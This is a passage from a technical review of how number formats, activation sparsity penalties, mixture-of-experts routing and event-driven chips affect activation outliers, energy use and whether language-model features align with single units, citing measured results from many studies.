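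Floating-point error grows roughly in proportion to the number being rounded. If we treat it as random, its effect on the next layer has the same form as dropout noise, a constant times Σhᵢ²wᵢ². Sharing a feature among several units therefore still helps slightly, but the constant is only about 0.0007 for the 8-bit format and 0.01 for most 4-bit values, compared with 0.11 for dropout at a rate of 10%. Rotation can also raise the sum if the largest activations are multiplied by small weights, which is why Jokar finds that rotation can increase the error on an ideal floating-point grid.

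Measurements also show that the benefit of spreading depends on the number format. *FLAMIA* (2026) tested a Hadamard rotation on attention vectors with outliers. The rotation raised the similarity between the rounded and exact outputs from 0.749 to 0.816 with MXFP4, but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.857 with NVFP4. It made no clear difference in training with either format.

*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that rotations helped already trained language models a great deal with MXFP4 but only a little with NVFP4. For NVFP4, rotating within each group of 16 values worked best. *OCGQuant* (2026) notes that rotating across many groups can make NVFP4 less accurate, because an outlier that would have affected one group then affects all of them.

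### Rounding a finished model

Most research on quantization studies models that are rounded after training, so the rounding can't affect what their units learned to represent. The research does show how much a model would benefit from more even activations.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated the residual stream of Llama 2 models with a Hadamard matrix before rounding. The neighbouring weights absorb this rotation, so it adds no work when the model runs. Inside the feed-forward layers, the elementwise function prevents the preceding weights from absorbing a rotation, so the model has to apply a Hadamard transform every time it runs, although the following matrix can absorb the inverse.

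With 4-bit weights, activations and stored attention vectors, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.10. With SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without rotating them, it rose to 83.12. Even after rotation, using smaller groups of 64 numbers lowered perplexity from 6.10 to 5.88. The 70-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.79 with 4 bits and only to 3.33 with 8 bits.

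*SpinQuant* (2024) learns the rotation instead of fixing it in advance. In one test of a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, perplexity was about 2 million with GPTQ, a method that rounds weights while compensating for earlier rounding errors. Learned rotations reduced it to 7.3, and adding Hadamard transforms while the model ran reduced it further, to 3.8.

Rotation helps much less if training hasn't produced outliers. Park and colleagues trained their outlier-free model and a matching Adam-trained one on a trillion tokens each, then rounded both to four bits.

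| Rounding method | Perplexity, Adam | Perplexity, outlier-free |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest value | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| GPTQ | 3,723 | 14.3 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

The Adam-trained model was useless without a full rotation, while the outlier-free one did about as well with GPTQ as with QuaRot.

He and colleagues had found a similar contrast in 2024 in models of 125 million parameters rounded to eight bits. Rounding raised the default model's perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4. With their block, which leaves out the usual normalization layers, and the SOAP optimizer, perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87. In the ordinary architecture, at the same learning rate, switching from Adam to SOAP alone lowered the rounded model's perplexity from 59.0 to 16.4.

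Kurtosis separated the good models from the bad ones in these tests, but it didn't reliably rank the bad ones. One model with a kurtosis of 44 had a perplexity of 216 after rounding, while another with a kurtosis of 61 had a perplexity of 59. He and colleagues trained all their models in standard precision, as Park and colleagues did, so the changes in architecture and optimizer made the activations more even without low-precision rounding during training.

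Rounding a trained model's weights slightly disturbs its features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) tracked features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into features that are rarely active. When the weights of Gemma 2 2B were rounded to six bits, 48.7% of the features responded to text somewhat differently, but none fell into the study's "damaged" category. The features became blurred, with no sign that they moved to other units.

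*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counted the neurons that contribute strongly to a model's predictions. Rounding increased the count in two smaller models, Phi-2 and Qwen 3B, and reduced it in Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B. These opposite results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency for rounding to spread or concentrate activity.

### Training with rounded numbers

Rounding during training can influence what a network learns, because the errors affect the loss. Many developers already train networks with 8-bit floating-point numbers, and several groups have trained language models mostly with 4-bit numbers.

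In the 2025 report, Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with NVFP4. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in eight bits. Its loss was less than 1% higher than the eight-bit version's for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. In a separate test with 8-billion-parameter models, training with MXFP4 took 36% more tokens than training with NVFP4 to reach the same loss.

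Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications, one for its output and two for the gradients of its activations and weights. Nvidia's researchers used Hadamard transforms only for the weight gradients, because they found no measurable benefit in the other two. The multiplication that produces the output therefore uses activations rounded along the units' own axes, so rounding could affect how features line up with units there, if it has any effect.

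Others also rotate only for the gradients. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) reports that Hadamard transforms help the gradients but harm the output calculation. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) made the same choice. After a trillion tokens, the loss of their 8-billion-parameter model was less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit version, and for a 30-billion-parameter model the gap was below 0.81%. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) describes a method for AMD chips that instead rotates before every multiplication it performs in MXFP4, including the output calculation when that is done in MXFP4.

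Training entirely in four bits is still difficult at scale. In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) used NVFP4 for every linear layer in models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 38 billion tokens. When Agrusa and colleagues used a similar method for all the layers of their 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Their successful runs kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits.

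Training in low precision doesn't necessarily push activations towards values that are easier to round. The graph of a rounding function is a staircase, with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its true gradient is useless for training. The usual solution is to calculate gradients as though rounding returned its input unchanged. Suppose the next layer computes

y = Σwᵢ(hᵢ + eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the rounding error. The gradient for the activations then treats the errors as fixed, even though a smaller outlier would reduce them.

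If the loss is the squared error in y and the rounding errors average out to zero, they add a term to the gradient for the weights, proportional to wᵢ times the average of eᵢ². This term makes the layer rely less on coarsely rounded coordinates, such as the outlier's neighbours, but nothing in this calculation shrinks the outlier. With dropout, the noise is a multiple of the activation, so the gradient does reflect the benefit of a smaller activation. A deep network might still adapt to rounding in less direct ways.

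In practice, outliers persist during 4-bit training. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked activations during such training in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*. Large values appeared briefly on different coordinates early on, then settled on a small, fixed set, much as they do in ordinary training. To compensate, the researchers corrected the rounding errors on those coordinates and kept some sensitive operations in higher precision. This reduced the loss gap from 0.94% to 0.58% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

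A more direct way to spread activations is to add a penalty. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) simulated 4-bit rounding during training and penalized the kurtosis of each layer's outputs. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 20 billion tokens, was competitive with a 16-bit one. For activations centred on zero and with a fixed total length, the kurtosis penalty works like the fourth-power penalty and favours spreading, which is nearly the opposite of the effect of an energy cost on firing.

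### What single units represent after training with a grid

The 4-bit pretraining studies report losses, benchmark scores and sometimes outliers, but they don't measure which features individual units represent. To test whether lower precision changes this, researchers would have to train the same model in 16 and 4 bits from the same starting weights, then compare how many units represent each feature.

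The closest evidence comes from small autoencoders. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, 2023) rounded the activation of each compressed unit to one of ten values, which the network learned separately for each unit. They also used unusually strong weight decay. They trained the networks on four sets of images with known factors, including Shapes3D, and scored how close each unit came to carrying information about only one factor, with 1 as a perfect score.

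| Autoencoder | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 |
| Whittington and colleagues' activity and weight penalties | 0.54 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 |
| Rounded units without strong weight decay | 0.63 |
| Rounded units sharing one list of values | 0.68 |
| Rounded units, full method | 0.76 |

Rounding during training can change what single units represent, and in these tests it aligned them with factors better than an explicit energy cost did. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) also found that rounding each unit separately balanced alignment and accurate reconstruction better than rounding several units together.

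Hsu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their method works so well. Limiting each unit to a small number of values probably helps. Suppose two factors each take ten evenly spaced values. A unit with ten values can represent either factor exactly, but it can't represent their sum without errors, because the sum takes 19 values. The benchmarks suit this method because their factors also take a limited number of values, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results look better.

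Low-precision arithmetic in a language model lacks most of these conditions. A 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 distinct values, but a layer can divide the information among thousands of units. Groups of units also share a scale that changes with the input, whereas each unit in Hsu and colleagues' model has its own fixed list of values. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect 4-bit training to align a language model's features with single units.

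## Skipping inactive neurons: measured savings in language models

Low-precision formats reduce the energy used by each multiplication. Skipping multiplications by zero is closer to what happens in the brain, where inactive neurons use less energy, but the savings so far are modest. In language models of up to 2 billion parameters, making more than 99% of feed-forward units inactive reduced energy use by 12 to 17%.

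### How a zero activation saves work

At the end of a feed-forward layer, each unit's activation multiplies that unit's row of output weights, and the layer adds up the results. If an activation is zero, the program can skip that row. This avoids both the multiplications and reading the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic when a model generates text one token at a time.

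Most current language models use a gated version of this layer, which has three weight matrices: gate, up and down. For an input vector x, unit i computes

hᵢ = σ(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are the unit's weights in the gate and up matrices, and σ is the activation function. The down matrix holds the unit's output weights. If σ(gᵢ·x) is zero, the program can skip that unit's up and down weights. But checking this requires calculating gᵢ·x, so the program has to compute the gate for every unit.

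This limits the savings, as Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*. The three matrices are the same size, so if a share s of the gates are zero, the number of operations falls by a factor of 3/(3 − 2s). This factor is 2.5 when 90% of the gates are zero, and it cannot exceed 3.

Computing a gate corresponds to the fixed energy use of a unit in the brain's budget (R), and activating the unit adds twice that amount (A = 2R). At this ratio, the most efficient code for representing 100 conditions uses ten units and activates three at a time, which gives 120 combinations. Each unit is then active for up to 36 conditions.

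Lomeli and colleagues also designed a gate that takes less work, by replacing most of the gate matrix with the product of two much thinner matrices. This raises the limit from 3 to 13.5, so A becomes 12.5R. The code that takes the least work then has two active units out of 15, the same code that Attwell and Laughlin calculated for the brain. Giving each condition its own unit would take the least work only if A were more than 85R. However, these comparisons assume that the designer can choose the number of units. In a layer that already has 100 units, the gates take the same work whatever the code, so activating one unit at a time takes the least work overall.

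With skipping, each active unit therefore adds computation. The total depends on the choice of axes, because rotating a vector usually turns its zeros into other numbers. Skipping also favours concentrating a feature, since spreading it over four units takes four times as much work as using one. But an activation of 0.01 takes as many operations as an activation of 100, whereas a biological neuron uses more energy the more it fires.

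### Why graphics processors gain less

A GPU runs its threads in groups that execute the same instruction together. If one thread can skip a zero, it usually still has to wait for the others in its group. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) adds that GPUs work best when they read memory in a regular pattern, but active units are scattered unpredictably, which makes memory access irregular.

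Processing many tokens together makes skipping harder, because each token activates different units. If each token activates a random 5% of the units, a batch of 32 tokens activates about 81% of them, so the program still has to read most of the weights. The sets of units that real tokens activate overlap more than random sets would, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The dense program is also very fast because it uses the chip's dedicated matrix circuits. Standard software for sparse multiplication often runs slower than dense multiplication, even though it performs far fewer operations (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*).

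Lomeli and colleagues compared predicted and measured speedups on a model with 5.8 billion parameters and 90% zeros, generating one token at a time. Based on the operation count, the feed-forward layers should run 2.5 times as fast with the standard gate, and on a GPU they ran 2.06 times as fast. With the gate that needs less computation, the predicted speedup was about 6 times and the measured speedup was 3.31 times. On a CPU, the researchers timed the whole model, which ran 1.53 times as fast with the standard gate and 1.88 times as fast with the other gate.

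### Language models trained to be silent

Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and Nvidia, trained language models with an explicit cost on activity and measured how much energy the resulting zeros saved. They used ReLU in the gate and added an L1 penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (1/L) Σₗ (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ |hₗₘₙ|

This is the average absolute activation across the N units in a layer, the M tokens in a batch and the L layers, multiplied by a coefficient λ that sets the penalty's strength.

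The main model has 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 units in each feed-forward layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 of these units were active for each token, so 84% were inactive. With a penalty of strength λ = 0.00002, the average fell to 29, or 0.5% of the units. Mean accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and common sense fell slightly, from 46.4% to 46.2%, and the loss rose by 1.9%. A slightly stronger penalty, λ = 0.00003, lowered accuracy to 44.8%.

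To benefit from the zeros, Cetin and colleagues wrote new GPU programs. The first computes all the gates with an ordinary dense multiplication. As it finishes each block of results, it packs the nonzero values and their positions into a short list. The second uses each token's list to read only the up and down weights of the active units. Tokens in the same passage tend to activate similar units, so many of these weights are already in the chip's fast memory.

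The table compares models trained with λ = 0.00002 and run with these programs to ordinary dense models of the same size.

| Parameters | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, sparse | Gain in speed | Energy per token, dense | Energy per token, sparse | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | 17.0% | 1.63 mJ | 1.43 mJ | 11.8% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 3.71 mJ | 3.17 mJ | 14.6% |
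| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | 18.8% | 5.73 mJ | 4.87 mJ | 15.0% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | 20.5% | 7.85 mJ | 6.51 mJ | 17.0% |

The savings grew with model size, partly because larger models had fewer active units, with an average of 24 in the largest and 39 in the smallest. A second measurement of the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a smaller saving of 12.1%, so differences of a few percentage points between rows may not mean much. Training was also up to 21.9% faster in the three larger models, but 1.5% slower in the smallest.

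Activity varied greatly between tokens. Fragments of web addresses and words such as "doesn", which make the next token easy to predict, activated the fewest units. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. Even under the strongest penalty, which left less than one unit active on average, a few tokens activated several hundred. When Grytskyy and Jolivet penalized spikes in a small spiking network, it likewise fired little or not at all for common inputs.

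With λ = 0.00002, the penalty also left more than 30% of the units inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. The researchers reactivated these units by repeatedly pushing their gate weights back towards random starting values. This raised accuracy slightly, to 46.6%, and left the average number of active units at 29.

### Why 99% silence saves only 15%

Skipping inactive neurons saves work in only part of the model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the up and down matrices account for about 42% of the weight multiplications. The rest are in the gates, the attention layers and the final step that predicts the next token, all of which run in full. The model ran 18.8% faster in measurements, compared with about 72% faster if the up and down matrices took no time and running time were proportional to the number of multiplications.

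Part of the difference comes from the time needed to find and list the active units. The remaining multiplications also run on general-purpose circuits, which are much slower than the dedicated matrix circuits that the dense model uses, so skipping helps only when very few units are active. On the unpenalized model, which had 911 active units, the new programs were slower than dense multiplication. Another model, trained with a gradually introduced penalty, had 108 active units. Although 98% of its units were silent, it used only 0.1% less energy than the dense model.

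Energy is power multiplied by time, and nearly all of the saving in the table came from time, because the silent units let the chip finish sooner. The 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 16% less time per token and used 15% less energy, so the chip's average power hardly changed. Power fell only under stronger penalties, by nearly 3%.

Cutting the number of active units in this language model by 97%, from 911 to 29, saved about a seventh of its energy, whereas silencing most of a brain's neurons would save most of its signalling energy. The saving was small because most of the model's energy goes to work it does whether its units are active or not. With skipping, energy still depends on activity over a narrow range, and the model with 108 active units used 14% more energy per token than the one with 29.

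Skipping inactive neurons saves even less energy in older feed-forward layers, which have no gate. The up matrix determines which units are active in these layers, so the program can skip work only in the down matrix. Cetin and colleagues measured an energy saving of 8.8% for a model without gates, compared with 12.5% for the gated model in the same test.

### Silence without a penalty

In the unpenalized model, 84% of activations were already zero, although its loss did not reward zeros. Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* by counting nonzero activations in the feed-forward layers of ReLU transformers during training. About half were nonzero at the start, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. By the end, the share had fallen to 3.0% in the language model T5-Base and 6.3% in an image classifier.

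In the first layer of a trained T5 model, every unit was active at least occasionally, and about 93.5% were active for less than 10% of the tokens, so these averages didn't come from a few always-active units and many dead ones. Larger models had a smaller percentage of active units, although widening a layer increased the number of active units.

Li and colleagues tested whether the structure of the data caused most neurons to be inactive. They trained image classifiers with random labels, with random images, and with an endless supply of random image-label pairs that never repeated. Activations became sparse in all three cases. With completely random labels, fewer than 10% of the units in each layer were active. The researchers suspect that the training process causes the sparsity. In a simplified network, they proved that the first gradient steps lower activations.

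The effect also appears in newer models. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that an average of 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia language model that uses squared ReLU. In a smaller model they trained themselves, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

These zeros don't necessarily save any operations. Zhu and colleagues use them to save memory, by storing only the nonzero activations for calculating gradients. This reduced memory use per token by about 30%, but the multiplications remained dense. The networks became mostly inactive even though inactivity saved no energy and the loss did not reward it. Sparse activity is therefore weak evidence for an energy cost, as Bricken and colleagues' experiments with noise also show.

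### Rotations that concentrate activations

Many language models use SiLU, a smooth activation function that almost never outputs exactly zero. Engineers can still skip work in such a model by treating its smallest activations as zero, but this loses some accuracy. The loss is smaller if a few coordinates hold most of the activation vector's length. For example, dropping one coordinate of (0.71, 0.71) loses half of the vector's squared length, but a 45-degree rotation turns the vector into (1, 0), and dropping the second coordinate then loses nothing.

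Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *La RoSA*. They rotate activations to concentrate them in fewer coordinates, whereas the rotations used for quantization spread them out. For each layer, they find the principal components of the residual stream vectors, rotate the stream onto them and keep only the largest coordinates. The neighbouring weights absorb most of the rotation, but the best directions differ between layers, so the model needs an extra multiplication to convert from one layer's axes to the next.

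On Llama 3 8B, dropping half of the activations raised perplexity from 6.13 to 7.71 without rotation and to 7.22 with a separate rotation for each layer. A single rotation for the whole model gave 7.76, slightly worse than no rotation. With half of the activations dropped, the model generated text 1.30 times as fast on an A100.

A large activation may have little effect on the output, because the next layer may give it a small weight. In *RoShift*, Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) therefore use both the activations and the weights to choose rotations that concentrate the effect on the output in fewer coordinates. When half of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B were dropped, the average squared error in the outputs was 2.11% without rotation, 1.33% with principal components and 0.70% with their method.

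Their accuracy tests suggest that concentration alone may achieve little. With 60% of the work skipped, average accuracy on 11 benchmarks was 41.3% without rotation and 39.4% with a rotation based only on activations. Accuracy rose to 44.9% when both the rotation and the choice of what to drop took the weights into account. The dense model scored 63.9%.

Song and colleagues got a larger improvement by subtracting each unit's median gate activation, so that a unit counts as silent when it is close to its usual value. A precomputed matrix then corrects the layer's output. This shift raised accuracy to 53.3% without rotation and to 57.1% with their rotation. A strongly active unit therefore requires no extra computation as long as its activation stays the same. This resembles Ali and colleagues' recurrent networks, in which some units learned to cancel the predictable part of the input.

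These rotations don't affect what individual feed-forward units represent. As with QuaRot, the neighbouring weights can't absorb a rotation of those units' activations, so both methods rotate only vectors in the residual stream. Both also work on models that are already trained. The rotations show that the residual stream's original axes aren't the best ones for skipping computation, which fits the argument that ordinary training gives features little reason to line up with those axes.

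### How the saving reaches training

Like the energy of bit flips, the energy saved by skipping zeros doesn't enter the loss. The hardware influences the network only through the researchers. They know that zeros save time, so they add a penalty to the loss and choose its strength by comparing speed with accuracy.

Lomeli and colleagues make this link explicit by setting a target, such as 90% zeros. At each training step, the penalty's strength, λ, rises by 3% if the model has too few zeros and falls by about the same amount if it has too many. λ therefore depends on the target and on how readily the model becomes sparse, not directly on the energy an active unit uses.

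The penalty also differs from the work the hardware does. The work a chip can skip depends on how many units are active, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty provides one by measuring the size of activations instead. It therefore resembles the energy used by spikes more closely than the actual work of running the model does.

Even so, the penalty's effect depends on the activation function. When Lomeli and colleagues applied an L1 penalty to a model that still used SiLU, it produced few zeros and the model got worse. They had to replace SiLU with a function that outputs zero for negative inputs. At 0.8 billion parameters, that change alone gave 69% zeros, and adding the penalty raised the share to 89%. The final loss was 0.68% higher than the dense model's.

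Many designers replaced ReLU with SiLU because it gave slightly better models, although this removed most of the zeros. Cetin and colleagues' SiLU model scored 47.1% with all its units active, compared with 46.4% for the ReLU version. Some developers have moved back to functions that produce zeros, as Nvidia did by using squared ReLU in Nemotron. If energy use has influenced which designs stay in use, other considerations have often outweighed it.

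### Whether the active units are more selective

Neither Cetin and colleagues nor Lomeli and colleagues report what the individual units in their models respond to. Whittington and colleagues' experiment with categories gives some reason to expect an L1 penalty to make units more selective, since most features of language are rare too. But if the penalty kills a third of the units, more features may have to share those that remain.

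The most direct evidence comes from a model that limits activity without penalizing it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small five-layer language models on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer in their main model has 8,192 units and sets all but the eight largest activations to zero. Lennie inferred a similar hard limit from the brain's energy supply, but the model's limit of 1 unit in 1,024 is stricter than his estimate of 1 neuron in 312.

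To measure selectivity, the researchers gave a language model the passages that activated a unit most strongly and asked it to describe what they had in common. The language model then used only that description to judge whether the unit would be active in 20 new examples, half of which activated the unit. The table shows the average share of correct judgements for 100 random units; guessing would score 0.5.

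| Model | Units per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Eight active units | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Adding units alone raised the score by about 0.1, and limiting activity raised it by another 0.2. The researchers inspected 20 randomly chosen units by hand and found that each responded to something recognisable, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. When they trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense unit mixed about 150 of the sparse units.

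So a strict limit on activity can make a language model's units much more selective, provided the model has plenty of them. Part of the gap in scores may come from the test itself, because it is easier to describe when a unit is active if it is rarely active. The models are also tiny and were trained on stories in simple language. Korznikov and colleagues caution that reducing activity can hide a unit's additional meanings without removing them, citing earlier work by Elhage and colleagues on a different activation function. Applying the same test to Cetin and colleagues' models, with and without the L1 penalty, would show whether penalizing activity has a similar effect at a larger scale.

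Ordinary language models may also rely on single units more than their low scores suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward units were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. They conclude that units are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as the features found by sparse autoencoders. This isn't direct evidence of selectivity, because a unit can matter for one task and still respond to unrelated things.

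*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained ReLU networks on artificial data in which every input belonged to one of several clusters. Many units specialized in one cluster, and about two thirds of those got more than half of their total squared activation from it. However, each cluster's centre lay along an input axis, which isn't the case in real text. Some selectivity can evidently come from the data and the activation function, so a test of the L1 penalty would need a ReLU baseline of the same width, not a SiLU one.

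## Mixture-of-experts models and event-driven chips: what is charged for

Skipping single silent units saves little on a GPU, because GPUs work best on large, regular blocks of numbers. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this problem by skipping whole blocks of units. Event-driven chips avoid it by doing most of their work only when a unit's output is nonzero. Both make the amount of work depend on the input, but only the chips use extra energy for each active unit.

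### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual feed-forward layer with N separate ones, the experts. A small matrix P, the router, multiplies each token's vector h to give every expert a score. The layer then runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by a number wₑ that comes from the score:

y = Σ wₑEₑ(h)

Tao and colleagues give the example of a layer that runs four of its 128 experts, or 3.125%, for each token. Each token uses a larger share of the whole model, because attention, the embeddings and the router run for every token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has this arrangement, and each token uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters, or 4.4%. Kimi K3, a newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters, runs 16 of 896 experts for each token, plus two that are always active.

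A mixture-of-experts model usually sends every token to the same number of experts, K. In Cetin and colleagues' sparse models, "formaldehyde" activated many more units than a fragment of a web address, but a mixture-of-experts model that uses four experts per token would perform the same number of operations for both.

### A price on blocks

Inside a chosen expert, the multiplications are dense, so concentrating a feature on one unit saves nothing.

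The choice of experts doesn't depend on the axes of the residual stream either. If a rotation R turns the stream's vector h into Rh, replacing the router's matrix P with PRᵀ gives the same scores, because PRᵀRh = Ph, so the same experts run. Each expert's input matrices can absorb the rotation in the same way, as can the other matrices that read from the stream.

Scoring an expert corresponds to the brain's resting energy use R, and running it corresponds to the extra energy use A. Scoring takes one multiplication per coordinate of h, while running a gated expert with 1,000 units takes 3,000 per coordinate, so A is about 3,000R. This is far above the 85R at which giving each of 100 conditions its own unit takes the least work. If only operations mattered, the best design would have a great many experts, each with one narrow purpose.

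But unused experts still occupy memory, and during training the system has to synchronize their gradients and update their weights. Tao and colleagues point out that this overhead scales with the total number of parameters, which in gpt-oss-120b is 23 times the number used for each token. In their early tests, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token barely changed. This overhead effectively raises R.

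### Equal use of experts

Without some correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Developers often prevent this with an extra term in the loss. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, use a standard version:

αN Σ fₑpₑ

Here fₑ is the share of tokens that go to expert e, pₑ is the average probability the router assigns to it, and α sets the strength. With 128 experts and one chosen per token, N Σ fₑpₑ is 1 if all experts are used equally and 128 if one expert gets everything.

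The balancing term affects training, but differently from an energy cost. An energy cost on spikes would favour keeping a rarely useful neuron silent, whereas the balancing term trains the router to send more tokens to rarely used experts. It also adds up use over a whole batch, so it doesn't reduce the number of experts any token activates.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that, for a simplified model, balancing makes the router ignore any direction that all the tokens' vectors share. Such a direction would otherwise push every token towards the same experts. They found this pattern in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b but not in Trinity-Mini, which has no balancing loss, though the two models also used different optimizers. The ignored direction depends on the data and need not align with any axis.

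Routers can also exploit the balancing term. In one training run, Tao and colleagues saw the term improve while actual use became less equal.

### Are experts or their units more selective?

A limit of K experts per token might still make units more selective indirectly. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this in toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, dividing a fixed total of 20 hidden dimensions among more and more experts. Superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. They call this "monosemanticity", by which they mean less overlap between features, not alignment with single units. However, the dense model reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the mixture-of-experts models did.

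Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested how well a simple classifier could detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, from the activations of units in 12 trained language models. They gave the classifier one unit, then two, four and so on up to 64. One unit was often nearly as good as many in mixture-of-experts models, but usually did much worse in dense models. The difference was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE, which has about 7 billion total parameters, also beat a dense model of that size from the same family, so total parameter count doesn't explain the result.

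But the test favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues report the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives mixture-of-experts models many more chances to score well. They also test each expert only on the tokens its router sends it. If 90% of those tokens contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1 without using the unit. Some of the apparent selectivity may therefore come from the router.

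The evidence on whole experts is more mixed. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe each expert from the passages where that expert contributed most, and most descriptions predicted well where the expert would be active. One expert, for example, closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. But Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that experts handle many unrelated things. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's use, then grouped the features by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

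The two methods measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. An expert's strongest contributions can share a theme even if the router also sends it many other kinds of token.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither related to saving energy, why unrelated features end up in the same expert. Features from different subjects rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Also, if a batch covers only a few subjects, the balancing term pushes the router to divide each subject among many experts.

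Combinations of experts seem to have clearer meanings than single experts. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded each token's top-scoring expert in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens that followed the same path often had related meanings, even across languages. For example, "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat shared a path. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths. In Attwell and Laughlin's two-out-of-15 code, a combination of units also identifies each condition, and each unit belongs to many combinations.

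Ye and colleagues also found that routers rely heavily on the coordinates with the largest activations. The top 2% of coordinates predicted a token's first-choice expert 38 to 78% of the time, compared with 1 to 4% for random sets of the same size. Trained routers evidently use special axes created by something else, such as Adam, although routing doesn't require them.

A cost per expert becomes a cost per unit only if the experts are tiny. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) comes close with rank-1 experts, which each read one direction and write one direction, much like a single unit. These experts developed clear specialities, as did the units in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse layers.

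### Fewer layers or fewer tokens

Some models reduce computation by using fewer layers for easy tokens, or by generating fewer tokens before they answer. Developers can penalize the number of layers or tokens during training, which can affect what a model learns. But an extra layer or token takes the same amount of computation whichever of its units are active, and rotating the activations doesn't change the number of layers or tokens. These methods therefore don't directly encourage features to align with single units.

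### Chips that wait for a signal

Event-driven chips, also known as neuromorphic chips, come much closer to the brain's arrangement. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each of which stores the weights for its own units. A core sends a message to the cores that hold the next layer only when a unit's output isn't zero. Those cores then fetch their weights for that input, multiply and add.

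Suppose each of 1,000 units feeds all 1,000 units in the next layer. If 10% of the first layer is active, 100 messages trigger 100,000 multiplications and additions instead of a million. The work each message triggers resembles the energy that a spike uses in receiving cells. But the 1,000 receiving units still have to compute their outputs, and, as with skipping on a GPU, a large activation takes no more work than a small one.

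Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, measured time and energy on Loihi 2 and two commercial chips, BrainChip's AKD1000 and SynSense's Speck. On Loihi 2 and the AKD1000, both time and energy fell linearly as more units went silent, provided that the share of silent units was the same in every layer. When some layers were much busier than others, the total number of silent units no longer predicted time or energy. The cores on these two chips synchronize at every step, so the busiest core determines how long the step takes, and an extra active unit on a lightly loaded core may add no time.

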